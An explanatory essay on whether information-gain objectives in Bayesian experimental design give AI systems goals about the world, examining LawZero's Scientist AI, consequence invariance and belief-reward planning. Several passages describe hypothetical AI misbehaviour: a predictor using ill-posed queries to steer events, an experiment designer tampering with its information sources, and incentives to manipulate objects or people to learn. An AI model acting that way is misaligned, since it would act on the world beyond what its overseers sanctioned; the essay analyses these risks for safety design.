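# Is an objective about a system's own beliefs a goal about the world?

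## The question and the quantities it turns on

Some computer systems choose what to observe next by how much they expect to learn from it. Statisticians have studied this practice, called Bayesian experimental design, since the 1950s, and roboticists and AI researchers now build it into machines that choose their own experiments. Such a system tries to maximize a number that measures a change in its own probabilities and does not refer to any preferred state of the world outside the system. Some researchers think it therefore has no goal about the world at all, which would make it safer than a system that works towards an outcome. Critics of that view point out that learning takes instruments, samples, records and people, so a system rewarded for learning may have reason to act on all of them.

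### Choosing an experiment

Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, describe a scientist who studies how a drug slows down an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or it may attach elsewhere on the enzyme. Models of these two mechanisms can fit the first measurements equally well. Suppose a laboratory system can do only one more run. It can either repeat the measurement under the old conditions or add a large amount of the molecule the enzyme acts on. Under the old conditions, the two models predict the same reaction rate, so the result would favour neither. With a large amount of the molecule, they predict different rates, so a system that scores each run by what it expects to learn will choose the second run.

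Yuh and colleagues built a system that makes choices of this sort. A language model proposes candidate equations, a numerical engine fits each one to the data and gives it a probability, and an optimiser then looks for the experimental conditions with the highest expected information gain. On four simulated benchmarks, the system ended with lower prediction error than the rival language-model agents. Its work divides between a *predictor*, which assigns probabilities to answers and chooses no actions, and an *experiment selector*, which picks experiments by how much information they are expected to give the predictor.

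The score itself takes a few definitions. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that the system gives to the hypotheses before it sees a result. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the result to give the *posterior*, which is the system's belief state once it has taken in the evidence. *Entropy*, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of information, captures how undecided a set of probabilities is:

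H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a settled question has an entropy of 0.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, turned this into a way of rating experiments. He had in mind research whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give the version now in common use. The *information gain* from a result is the fall in entropy from prior to posterior. Since nobody knows the result in advance, the system works with the average over possible results, the *expected information gain* (EIG):

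EIG = H(prior) − expected H(posterior)

Suppose the two enzyme mechanisms are equally likely, and the run with the added molecule points to the right one 90% of the time, whichever it is. The prior entropy is 1 bit. After either result, the favoured mechanism has a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9 by Bayes' rule, and the entropy falls to 0.469 bits. The expected information gain is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Repeating the run under the old conditions leaves the probabilities at 50–50, so its expected information gain is 0.

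Running the same test a second time, with independent errors, reduces entropy by less on average than the first run did. The new result has an 82% chance of agreeing with the old one, which would raise the probability of the favoured mechanism to about 98.8%. If it disagrees, which has an 18% chance, the system returns to 50–50 and its entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1. The expected reduction is 0.211 bits. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, explains that in general new data reduce entropy on average, though not for every result, and that the expected reduction is zero only when the data and the unknown quantity are independent.

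There is another way to measure the same learning, and the choice matters once a system receives a reward for each result. Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior in either direction:

D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ posterior × log₂(posterior / prior)

Averaged over possible results, relative entropy equals the expected fall in entropy, which is 0.211 bits for the second run. For a single result, the two measures can differ in sign. The disagreeing result scores −0.531 bits under entropy reduction and +0.737 bits under relative entropy. A system rewarded for entropy reduction therefore loses reward when evidence makes it less certain, while a system rewarded for relative entropy gains.

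Two other features of EIG come up repeatedly in arguments about it. First, EIG is averaged using the system's own probabilities for the results, so a test that the system wrongly believes to be 90% reliable still scores 0.531 bits. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method works only as well as the model matches the process that produces the data. Second, someone has to specify the quantity to learn about, which Rainforth and colleagues allow to be almost anything, from a model's parameters to the output of an algorithm. If the quantity is a fact about the enzyme, a fair coin toss has an EIG of zero, even though its result has an entropy of 1 bit.

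### Four objectives about beliefs

Expected information gain is one of several objectives that depend on a system's belief state. Discussions of "curious" or "truth-seeking" AI often conflate four of them, although quite different things would maximise each.

| Belief objective | What it measures | What would maximise it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probability the system gives to the true answer | Full confidence in whichever answer is true |
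| Certainty | How low the entropy of the belief state is | Full confidence in any answer, true or false |
| Expected information gain about a fixed question | The expected fall in entropy on that question from the next experiment | A test that would settle the question, run while all answers are still equally likely |
| Open-ended learning progress | Belief change added up over questions the system finds for itself | A supply of fresh questions on which evidence keeps shifting its beliefs |

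A system can be certain but inaccurate. If it gives one mechanism 90%, its entropy is 0.469 bits whether or not that mechanism is the real one. A common proper scoring rule measures accuracy by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth. Under this rule, the system's penalty is 0.152 bits if it is right and 3.32 bits if it is wrong. Accuracy therefore depends on the true answer, which is outside the belief state, but it doesn't value one answer above another.

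Lindley, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts, suggested the negative entropy of the final posterior, which is certainty, as a natural utility for someone who wants to learn. When a system chooses its next experiment, the prior entropy is the same for every option, so the experiment with the highest expected certainty also has the highest expected information gain. But a system that is already sure has a perfect score for certainty and no expected information gain left.

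A fixed question also limits the total information a system can expect to gain. The enzyme question starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected gain is 0.531 bits from the first run and 0.211 from the second, so the expected gains from all further runs can total at most 0.258 bits. An open-ended objective has no such limit, because the system can move on to another question.

Open-ended objectives are already in use. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gave a system datasets from fields such as biology and economics, but no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis and polls a language model repeatedly on whether it is true, then runs a statistical analysis and polls the model again with the results. The hypothesis counts as a surprise if the model's average belief crosses 50%, and the search returns to regions that produced surprises. Across 21 datasets,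 with a budget of 500 hypotheses each, the method found 5–29% more surprises than other search strategies. Human specialists were also surprised by about two thirds of the hypotheses that the system counted as surprises.

Part of that score arose because the system's beliefs were not updated as it made discoveries. A follow-up paper, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and McCallum, 2026), had the language model retrieve its earlier discoveries before stating a prior. Under this method, 37.5% of the original surprises proved spurious, because a model with access to its earlier discoveries would have predicted them. How much a system can learn depends on what it already believes, and the targets of an open-ended objective change as those beliefs change.

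### Two senses of "a goal about the world"

An objective can be about beliefs in the sense that it is a function of them. Expected information gain (EIG) fits this description because it depends only on the system's probabilities. Any two situations in which those probabilities are the same get the same score. A *world-state reward* instead depends on the world outside the system, such as how much dust a robot removes from a floor.

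The phrase can also refer to what pursuing the objective gives a system reason to do. A system has an *incentive to act on* a variable in the world if it can change that variable in a way that would raise the score.

An objective can measure a system's beliefs and still reward a change to the world. Suppose a robot has to find out which of two equally likely objects is inside a closed box. With the lid on, its camera sees the same picture in both cases, so looking gives 0 bits of information. With the lid off, the camera identifies the object correctly 90% of the time, and looking gives 0.531 bits. The objective has no term for the lid, but a plan that removes it scores 0.531 bits higher than a plan that leaves it on, so the robot has an incentive to remove it.

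Roboticists treat this as routine. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review, covers robots that push obstructing objects aside, open containers or turn a part over because no camera position would reveal what they need, and it cautions that the extra information comes with greater physical risk. In *RUMI*, a system by Zhong, Fazeli and Berenson (2024), in *RUMI*, a robot arm feels for a movable object, such as a mug, that its camera can see only in part. The stated problem is pure expected information gain about the object's position and orientation, and no position counts as better than any other. But touching a mug can shift it, and a badly chosen movement could push it out of the arm's reach. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a separate cost for movements likely to do so. That cost is a term about the state of the world, which the designers had to supply because the planner's information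 term did not protect the mug by itself. (A planner that looked far enough ahead might have kept the mug within reach anyway, since a lost mug has nothing more to teach it.)

The standard mathematics makes this easy to overlook. Rainforth and colleagues note that researchers usually assume the prior is independent of the chosen design, which fits experiments that don't change the answer to the question being studied. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026), a robotics paper, observes that planning frameworks often go further and treat perception as having no physical effect. Its counterexample is a push, which can reveal whether an object is movable but can also move it.

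The actions available to a system matter as much as the formula for its objective. AutoDiscovery and the robot arm both use the distance between a prior and a posterior. But AutoDiscovery only runs code on existing datasets, and Agarwal and colleagues note that in their setting a test does not change the state for later actions. The arm can move the object it is trying to locate. Similar objectives therefore give AutoDiscovery a reason to choose a different analysis and the arm a reason to reach into a cupboard.

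Three positions have formed around the question:

- **A belief objective is not a goal about the world.** Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, who propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI", take goal-directedness to mean preferring one environmental outcome to another, and a system trained only to explain its data has no such preference.
- **It is an ordinary reward in another form.** Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, puts information gain in the place where a reinforcement learner normally has its reward, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives the same quantity from decision theory by way of scoring rules.
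- **It depends on whether beliefs or actions are judged.** The same quantity may be harmless as a standard for a predictor's probabilities and yet work as a goal for the selector that acts to raise it.

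## The case that a belief objective is not a goal about the world

The designers of the Scientist AI have argued at the greatest length that a system can learn about the world without having a goal for it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, and his co-authors proposed the design in 2025. LawZero, a research organisation where several of them work, is now building it and has revised the argument in its 2026 papers. The 2025 proposal included a predictor and an experiment selector, and the argument is much stronger for the predictor.

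### A preference between outcomes

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. *Intelligence* is the ability to gain knowledge and use it. *Goal-directedness*, the property in dispute, means breaking a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. On this account, having a goal involves an arbitrary choice between that goal and its negation.

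The designers illustrate the definition with two classifiers. Suppose a classifier has to label blurred photographs, half of which show cats and half dogs. Under log-likelihood training, its average logarithmic penalty is lowest when it gives "cat" a probability of 1/2, which is the true frequency. If every cat photograph instead counts double, the average penalty is lowest at 2/3. The extra sixth comes from the weighting, since half the photographs still show cats. Bengio and colleagues say that the log-likelihood classifier has no goal, because its objective follows naturally from making observations, while the weighted one has a preference.

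*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), keeps both the definition and the classifiers, and also applies the definition to language models. A model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor of that text. Further training by reinforcement learning can give it goals. A prompt that describes a goal can also do this, because the model imitates text written by people with goals.

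Expected information gain does well by this standard. In the enzyme example, the run with the added molecule has an expected gain of 0.531 bits, and the gain would be the same if the two mechanisms swapped names. The objective counts only the expected change in probabilities, so it gives the system no reason to slant the evidence towards either mechanism. The system would have such a reason if a drug company rewarded it for showing that the drug competes with the enzyme's usual molecule.

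### Training on a fixed dataset

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also argue from how the system learns. A reinforcement learner raises its reward by changing its surroundings, but the Scientist AI, they write, improves its training score only by changing its own internal parameters. Its "environment" is a static dataset and a prior that the designers chose in advance, and nothing it does in the world feeds back into the score.

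The score also has a single best solution, because the prior and the data determine one correct probability for every question. A fully trained predictor therefore cannot choose between answers by their effects. This fails when a question assumes something the system gives zero probability. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, so every answer fits the objective equally well, and a hidden process could pick one to influence events. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that would reject such questions, using a second copy of the system to check for harm. They also want the predictor to keep no memory between queries, since an agent needs some lasting record of what it is pursuing.

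The argument so far applies to a predictor that does not choose its data. Science also needs new data, and the designers claim that their system can help choose it without becoming an agent.

### How the experiment generator would work

In the proposed research cycle, the Scientist AI starts from existing observations and forms a set of competing theories, each with a probability. A separate network suggests experiments that would distinguish the theories, and humans run or simulate the experiments. The results go into the dataset and the cycle repeats.

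The number of possible experiments is too large for the system to score each one. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest training two more networks, an information-gain estimator and an experiment generator, as follows:

1. An exploratory version of the generator proposes a candidate experiment.
2. The Scientist AI samples a theory relevant to that experiment, in line with its current probabilities.
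3. It samples a result, on the assumption that the theory is true and that someone runs the experiment.
4. It computes the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and the estimator learns to predict this number from the description of the experiment alone.
5. The estimator's output serves as the reward for training the generator.

In the standard formula for information gain, the quantity in step 4 is

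log₂ [ P(result | theory, experiment) / P(result | experiment) ]

For the enzyme run with the added molecule, a result that points to the sampled mechanism has a probability of 0.9 if that mechanism is real and 0.5 overall, which gives +0.848 bits. A misleading result has a probability of 0.1 if that mechanism is real and 0.5 overall, which gives −2.322 bits. Nine in ten simulated results point to the sampled mechanism, so the average is 0.531 bits, the same expected information gain as before. An estimator that learns this average can score a new design without simulating it many times.

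The generator is a GFlowNet, a network that samples objects in proportion to a reward instead of always producing the one with the highest reward. Suppose a smaller dose of the molecule would yield 0.177 bits. If these were the only two designs, a GFlowNet whose reward is the number of bits would propose the large dose three times out of four, while a maximiser would propose it every time. However, Bengio and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that changing a GFlowNet's "temperature" setting can turn it into an approximate optimiser.

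The generator is trained entirely inside the computer. The Scientist AI supplies the theories, results and probabilities, and no reward comes from a real experiment. This differs from how a robot learns by trial and error in a laboratory, but the difference doesn't show that the generator lacks a goal. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself, and the designers count chess programs as goal-directed.

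Bengio and colleagues consider whether their system might end up like a reinforcement learner trained in a simulation, and they name three differences. The Scientist AI maintains many hypotheses instead of learning one reward-maximising policy. It answers each query afresh, with no lasting record of events in the world. It also takes questions of every type, not just questions about which actions would reach a goal. The predictor fits this description well. The experiment generator could also work without memory, but it only proposes actions, and it is a policy trained on a reward, even though it samples according to that reward instead of maximising it. The designers accept that the risks of instrumental goals could return if someone asks the system for plans of action, and an experiment is such a plan, though usually a short one.

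The 2025 design protects the outside world mainly through a guardrail that screens the proposed experiments and people who run them. Under the designers' breakdown of agency, these measures limit the generator's affordances but do not change its goal-directedness. They are still worth having, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain.

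### Consequence invariance

The 2026 papers base the case on a property of training called *consequence invariance*, which means, roughly, that training gives the predictor no signal about what its predictions lead to. Fornasiere and colleagues reason that without this signal, training cannot teach the predictor to slant its estimates towards those with good effects. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, explain that the predictor can still forecast how an action would change the world, but that causing the change does not raise its training objective.

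Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make this a requirement for every part of training: the loss, the rule for updating the network and the choice among saved versions. None of these may reward or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are actual, predicted or desired. For example, LawZero could not release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts came out better after release. Observations made after release may enter a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

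A ban on explicit signals might miss an implicit one, so the paper adds a mathematical test. It imagines a shuffle, written σ, that sends each possible world to another possible world. The shuffle has to leave the past as it is and preserve the prior probability of every event. Swapping heads and tails in tomorrow's toss of a fair coin is a simple case. If Q(y | x) is the probability that the predictor gives to y on condition x, the predictor is consequence-invariant when every such shuffle satisfies

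Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

A predictor that gives 0.7 to heads fails, because it gives only 0.3 to tails, and nothing in the past or the prior distinguishes the two. The corresponding condition on a training objective J is

J(Q) = J(σQ)

where σQ is the predictor with its answers shuffled. Training itself must be symmetric too: if an update from one predictor to another has a certain probability, the shuffled update must have the same probability.

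The Bayesian posterior passes this test because it depends only on the prior and the data, which the shuffle does not change. So a loss that measures distance from the posterior also passes, as long as the mix of training questions is symmetric.

An objective that favours one future over another violates invariance. Suppose the training loss is lower when releasing a predictor makes heads more likely. Then a predictor whose release favours heads has a lower loss than a mirror image that forecasts equally well but whose release favours tails. The mirror image is the shuffled version of the first predictor, so invariance requires the two losses to be equal. Bengio and colleagues present this as an argument about a standard class of violations, not as a theorem covering all of them.

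An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how much the choice of symmetry matters. A number moves one step left or right at each tick, and the predictor's published forecast of a rightward step makes that step more likely, within limits. Left and right are otherwise alike. If a predictor that is invariant under swapping left and right leans right at +3, it must lean left by the same amount at −3, so it cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides. It can steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place. They acknowledge that the test does not protect against a target that the symmetry leaves unmoved.

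### What the 2026 argument leaves open

Consequence invariance does not guarantee a safe predictor, since training might still arrive at a dangerous one by accident. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper bounds that chance:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors to be found among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. These numbers only illustrate the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They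 expect C to be small mainly because invariance leaves training with no direct signal that leads towards the dangerous predictors. But they concede that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, so the case for a low bound depends on the arguments that both are small.

The paper acknowledges several limits. It covers only misalignment that arises in the predictor itself, which leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and groups of interacting predictors. It judges harm by the ideal posterior, which may miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. It specifies but does not supply the process that would turn raw text into attributed statements such as "this company said its product is safe". It leaves the exact relation between the ban on consequence signals and the mathematical test to future work. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify invariant training from a system's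 behaviour.

They also assume that nobody has engineered the data to push the posterior in a harmful direction. That assumption is easier to accept for an archive of past observations than for data that another part of the same system picked.

### Fitting beliefs and seeking evidence

The 2026 overview differs from the 2025 proposal on experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say in their conclusion that the Scientist AI neither performs experiments nor desires new understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. A footnote describes two theories that fit all past observations equally well. The system averages over both instead of looking for an experiment to separate them. It has no drive to resolve the uncertainty by intervening in the world, and offers "no channel through which a user could instill one". Bengio and colleagues likewise train their predictor towards the posterior on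 a fixed dataset "and not to resolve uncertainty any further than that".

Such a system would report 50–50 odds for the two enzyme mechanisms and do nothing more, whereas the 2025 generator would propose the run with the added molecule. The two descriptions are compatible if the footnote is about the predictor alone, but then its remark about users is too strong for any larger system. A user could attach an experiment generator to the predictor by following the 2025 method. Bengio and colleagues also pointed out in 2025 that someone could make an agent by repeatedly asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

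By denying the drive to experiment, LawZero in effect concedes that its defence of fitting beliefs does not extend to seeking evidence. When a predictor fits its beliefs to a fixed dataset, it is scored against a target that the prior and the data have already settled. Heating a sample or persuading a technician would not change that target. Expected information gain, however, depends on a result that does not yet exist, and the choice of experiment affects which results can occur. According to the overview, consequence invariance rules out objectives that optimise for anticipated future performance. Expected information gain about a question is very nearly a measure of how much better the system expects to answer it later.

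An appendix to the 2026 paper addresses the objection that a competitive AI would have to run experiments and use tools. Bengio and colleagues reply that humans can do the acting, or a *scaffold* can, meaning the software that surrounds the predictor and decides when to call it. They add that any learned component that selects tool calls should define success as improving J, not as achieving effects in the world. This works for calculations, which can bring the predictor closer to the posterior on its present data, but not for experiments. A predictor that had computed the posterior perfectly would have a loss of 0 and still be uncertain between the two enzyme mechanisms. The run with the added molecule would be expected to provide 0.531 bits of information, but there would be no loss left to reduce, so a component that pursued only improvements in J would have no reason to request the run.

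The rule therefore avoids the problem by excluding the kind of learning that makes experiments worthwhile. That may be the right choice for a guardrail, which has to judge proposed actions and can report its uncertainty. But the rule gives the experiment generator no defence of its own.

### Expected information gain under the formal test

Neither of LawZero's 2026 papers applies consequence invariance to expected information gain. The definition covers predictors, which output probabilities, but a selector outputs experiments. One could naturally extend the definition by treating the chosen experiment as the deployed output and asking whether the selector's score stays the same under every permitted shuffle, though neither paper does this.

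Suppose a system is scored on how much it learns about tomorrow's toss of a fair coin, and its selector can either watch the toss or ignore it. Watching is worth 1 bit, and it is still worth 1 bit if heads and tails are swapped, so the score favors neither result. This neutrality makes it attractive to say that a belief objective is not a goal about the world. But swapping heads and tails doesn't change whether the system knows the result, so the swap can't show whether the selector is working towards knowing it.

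A different shuffle shows that expected information gain is not invariant. Suppose that, under the prior, the laboratory is equally likely to do either of the two enzyme runs. The shuffle pairs each future in which the laboratory adds the molecule with one in which it repeats the old measurement, keeping the random noise the same and recomputing the result. This preserves the prior and leaves the past unchanged, including the enzyme's real mechanism. A selector that always adds the molecule scores 0.531 bits, while its shuffled counterpart, which always repeats the old measurement, scores 0. An invariant objective would give both selectors the same score.

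The written requirement supports the same conclusion. It forbids training from ranking predictors by the predicted consequences of deploying their outputs, and the information-gain estimator ranks experiments by the predicted effect of running them. The requirement makes no exception for effects on the system's own beliefs, and in this case those effects occur only if someone adds the molecule to a real sample. Both points weigh against the possible reply that the predicted effect is a change in beliefs and not an event in the world.

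The failure depends on the prior. If the laboratory were already 90% likely to add the molecule, this particular swap would no longer preserve the prior, so the test would not apply to it. Bengio and colleagues accept in general that their definition is only as neutral as the prior is even. The failure is also not specific to information. A selector that ranked the runs by cost would fail in the same way, and a score that passed would have to rate both runs equally, which would make it useless for choosing between them.

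So consequence invariance can protect a predictor but not a component whose job is to choose experiments. In LawZero's design, that component would have to be part of the scaffold, where Bengio and colleagues require every selection to follow explicit, audited criteria. They leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work.

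## The case that it is an ordinary reward in another form

Statisticians showed decades ago that expected information gain follows from an ordinary decision problem, in which someone states an opinion about the world and receives a reward that depends on the facts. AI researchers later proved a similar result for systems that plan many steps ahead. If these results settle the question, a system that seeks information has the same kind of objective as one that seeks any other reward, and a system that selects experiments deserves no special trust.

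### From honest forecasts to information gain

The argument starts with a way of paying forecasters. A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a forecast once the answer comes out. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting their real probabilities, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. (Both definitions assume that the forecast does not influence the event.)

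Some rules that look fair are not proper. Suppose a chemist gives one of the two enzyme mechanisms a probability of 0.9, and her score is the probability that her forecast put on the real mechanism. She can expect 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if she reports 0.9, but 0.9 if she reports 1, so she gains by exaggerating. The logarithmic score, which is log₂ of that same probability and is at most 0, removes this incentive. She can then expect −0.469 from reporting 0.9, −0.677 from reporting 0.99 and −1 from reporting 0.5.

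The value −0.469 is the negative entropy of her belief state, which is where the link to information gain comes from. In what follows, q(θ) is the probability that a forecast q gives to hypothesis θ.

1. If θ is true, the forecast q scores log₂ q(θ).
2. Without an experiment, the best forecast is the prior p, because the score is proper. Its expected score is Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ) = −H(prior).
3. After a result y, the best forecast is the posterior, and its expected score is −H(posterior after y).
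4. Before the experiment nobody knows y, so the expected score with the experiment is the average of step 3 over the possible results: −expected H(posterior).
5. The experiment therefore improves the expected score by H(prior) − expected H(posterior), which is the expected information gain.

For the run with the added molecule, the expected score rises from −1 to −0.469, an improvement of 0.531, the same figure as before.

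Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, argued in the other direction, from utility to information. Decision theory tells a scientist to choose a utility function and then pick the design with the highest expected utility, but scientists seldom have a clear idea of what their results are worth. Bernardo treated the scientist's report, a whole probability distribution, as the decision, and asked what utility function would suit it. A blog post with the same title, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, sets out the conditions. The function has to be smooth and strictly proper. It also has to be *local*, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the true answer and not on how the forecaster spread the rest. Every function that meets these conditions has the form

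u(q, θ) = A log q(θ) + B(θ)

where A is a positive constant and B can be any function of the truth. The post's author admits that locality is harder to motivate than properness, and other proper scores become available without it.

The free term B(θ) matters to whether the objective is neutral between facts. Suppose a company would profit if its drug competes with the enzyme's usual molecule, so that B is 5 in that case and 0 otherwise. Before the run, B averages 2.5. After the run, it averages 4.5 or 0.5, depending on the result. The two results are equally likely, so the overall average is still 2.5. B therefore cancels when runs are compared, and the company would choose the same run as a scientist with no stake in the answer.

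So someone who picks experiments by expected information gain may still care a great deal about the facts. B cancels as long as the experiment cannot change them. If an action could raise the probability of the profitable mechanism from 50% to 60%, B would add 0.5 to its value. A designer who programs in expected information gain alone has set B to zero, so the company's bias would not appear in that system, but the derivation does not rule out such a bias in general.

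### Every measure of uncertainty has a decision behind it

Entropy is one of many ways to measure uncertainty. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, defined the information in an experiment as the expected fall in whatever measure of uncertainty the experimenter adopts. He thought the right measure would typically depend on how the experimenter means to use the knowledge.

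The connection is easiest to see on a graph with the probability of one hypothesis on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and expected payoff on the vertical axis. Each available decision is a straight line, because its expected payoff is a weighted average of its payoffs under the two hypotheses. The best decision at each probability gives the expected payoff on the top edge of all the lines. That edge is *convex*, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Flipping it upside down gives a concave measure of uncertainty. The construction also works in reverse, because a smooth convex curve is the top edge of its own tangents, and each tangent gives the payoffs of one possible decision.

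In a later paper, DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, works through three decision problems and the value that each gives to a belief state:

| Decision | Payoff | Value of a belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a number | Minus the squared error | Minus the variance |
| State a probability distribution | Logarithm of the probability given to the truth | Minus the entropy |
| Name the true hypothesis | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | The largest probability |

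In the simplest version of the enzyme example, the chemist has to name the true hypothesis. Her best guess has a 0.5 chance of being right before the run and a 0.9 chance after it. The run is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to someone who will receive 1 for a correct answer, and this calculation uses no measure of uncertainty.

The choice of payoff does affect which experiments are worth doing. A second, independent run is worth 0.211 bits under the logarithmic score, but nothing to the chemist who only has to name a mechanism. She keeps her guess if the second result agrees with the first, and if it disagrees, she is back at 50–50 and may as well keep it. Her chance of being right is therefore 0.9 with or without the second run. A third run could break the tie and would raise her chance to 0.972, so she would have a reason to do two extra runs but not just one.

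DeGroot also used decision problems to value a single result that leaves someone less certain. He takes the new belief state as correct and asks how much worse the old decision would have been. Suppose the second run disagrees and brings the chemist from 90% back to 50%. Her expected score is now −1.737 if she still reports 90%, and −1 if she reports 50%. The result is worth the difference, 0.737 bits, which is the relative entropy between the two belief states. On this account, a result that increases uncertainty has positive value because it corrects misplaced confidence.

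DeGroot's argument blurs Lindley's distinction between reaching decisions and gaining knowledge, because choosing a curve to measure knowledge amounts to choosing a utility function for some decision problem. The argument is mathematically sound, but it shows only that such a problem exists, not that anyone faces it. A scientist who uses entropy, for example, may never report a forecast to anyone.

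### Rewards for beliefs in sequential planning

These results cover one experiment at a time. A robot takes many actions in sequence, some of which change its surroundings. The standard model for this is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step, the system cannot directly see the state of the world. It takes an action, which may change the state, and receives an observation that depends on the new state. It then updates its belief state by Bayes' rule. The reward R(s, a) depends on the state s and the action a. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on its beliefs, with the highest expected total reward.

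An ordinary reward of this kind cannot directly express a wish to know something. The system's expected reward for an action is

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability of state s. Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, point out that this quantity is necessarily linear in the belief state. Suppose a designer sets the reward at 1 when the first mechanism is real and also at 1 when the second is real, so as to favour neither. A system that knows the mechanism then expects 1, but so does a system at 50–50. Veiga and Renoux (2023), in *From Reactive to Active Sensing*, a survey, describe the many approaches that researchers have developed to get round this limitation.

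Araya, Buffet and colleagues (2010) introduced the ρPOMDP in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*. In this model, the reward can be a function of the belief state itself, such as its negative entropy. They proved that if this function is convex, the value of following the best policy is convex too. Planning software can then approximate the reward function as closely as its users like with a finite number of linear pieces.

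*Decision-theoretic planning under uncertainty with information rewards for active cooperative perception* (Spaan, Veiga and Lima, 2015) keeps the ordinary reward and changes the actions instead. Each action in the model combines a normal action, such as switching on a camera, with a *prediction action*, which names a state but does not affect the state or what the system observes. In the simplest version, the system receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

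Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, proved that the two models are equivalent when the belief reward is *piecewise linear and convex*, meaning that it is the top edge of a finite set of straight lines (or flat planes, if there are more than two states). The conversion keeps the states, observations and normal actions, and adds one prediction action for each line. The reward for making that prediction in state s is the line's height where the system is certain of s. Any policy in the first model then has the same expected total reward as a policy in the second that takes the same normal actions and always adds the best available prediction. A similar conversion works in the other direction, so a theorem about one model also holds for the other.

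Their example uses two states and approximates negative entropy with two tangents, at beliefs of 30% and 70%. The conversion produces a reward of −0.35 for a correct prediction and −1.21 for a wrong one, which are very nearly the natural logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3. The approximation therefore amounts to a logarithmic score for a forecaster who may only say "70%" or "30%", and each further tangent adds another permitted forecast. In a simulated tracking task, performance improved as Satsangi and colleagues went from one tangent per state to three, and a fourth made no difference.

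They also compared the system with one rewarded for seeing a person. Ten cameras covered ten cells, and the planner could use one at a time to follow someone walking between the cells. The planner rewarded for seeing her kept watching the cell where it believed she was. The planner rewarded for correct predictions did this only until it had a good estimate, then checked the neighbouring cells where she might go next, and it found her sooner when she moved. Standard planning methods with a reward for correct predictions can thus produce the exploratory behaviour that people associate with curiosity.

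### Where the translation fails

The exact proof by Satsangi and colleagues does not cover entropy itself, because entropy is a smooth curve with infinitely many tangents. This limitation applies mainly when the system must choose from a finite set of predictions. If it can report any probability, its best expected logarithmic score equals minus the entropy exactly, as in Bernardo's result.

A belief reward that is not convex is a more serious exception. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning (Revised version)*, describe a system that monitors a museum and is rewarded when its largest probability for a visitor's location passes a threshold. Under the same rule in the enzyme example, with a threshold of 0.85, the system is 90% sure after one run and has its full reward of 1. A second run has an 18% chance of returning it to 50–50, where the reward is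 0, so its expected reward falls to 0.82. The system would do better to refuse the second run even if it were free. Someone rewarded for correct predictions would have no reason to refuse, since they could always ignore the result. Thomas and colleagues also mention systems that try to keep an adversary ignorant, or to learn some facts about a household while staying ignorant of confidential ones. The model with prediction actions cannot represent these objectives either.

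Rewarding the information gain at every step causes a different problem. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) notes that not every decision process over beliefs has the same best policy as some POMDP. The equivalence requires the reward to be convex in the current belief, and Wei proves that a reward containing expected information gain is concave. A system that is already certain therefore expects the least reward for its next gain, whereas it would expect the most if it were rewarded for accurate predictions.

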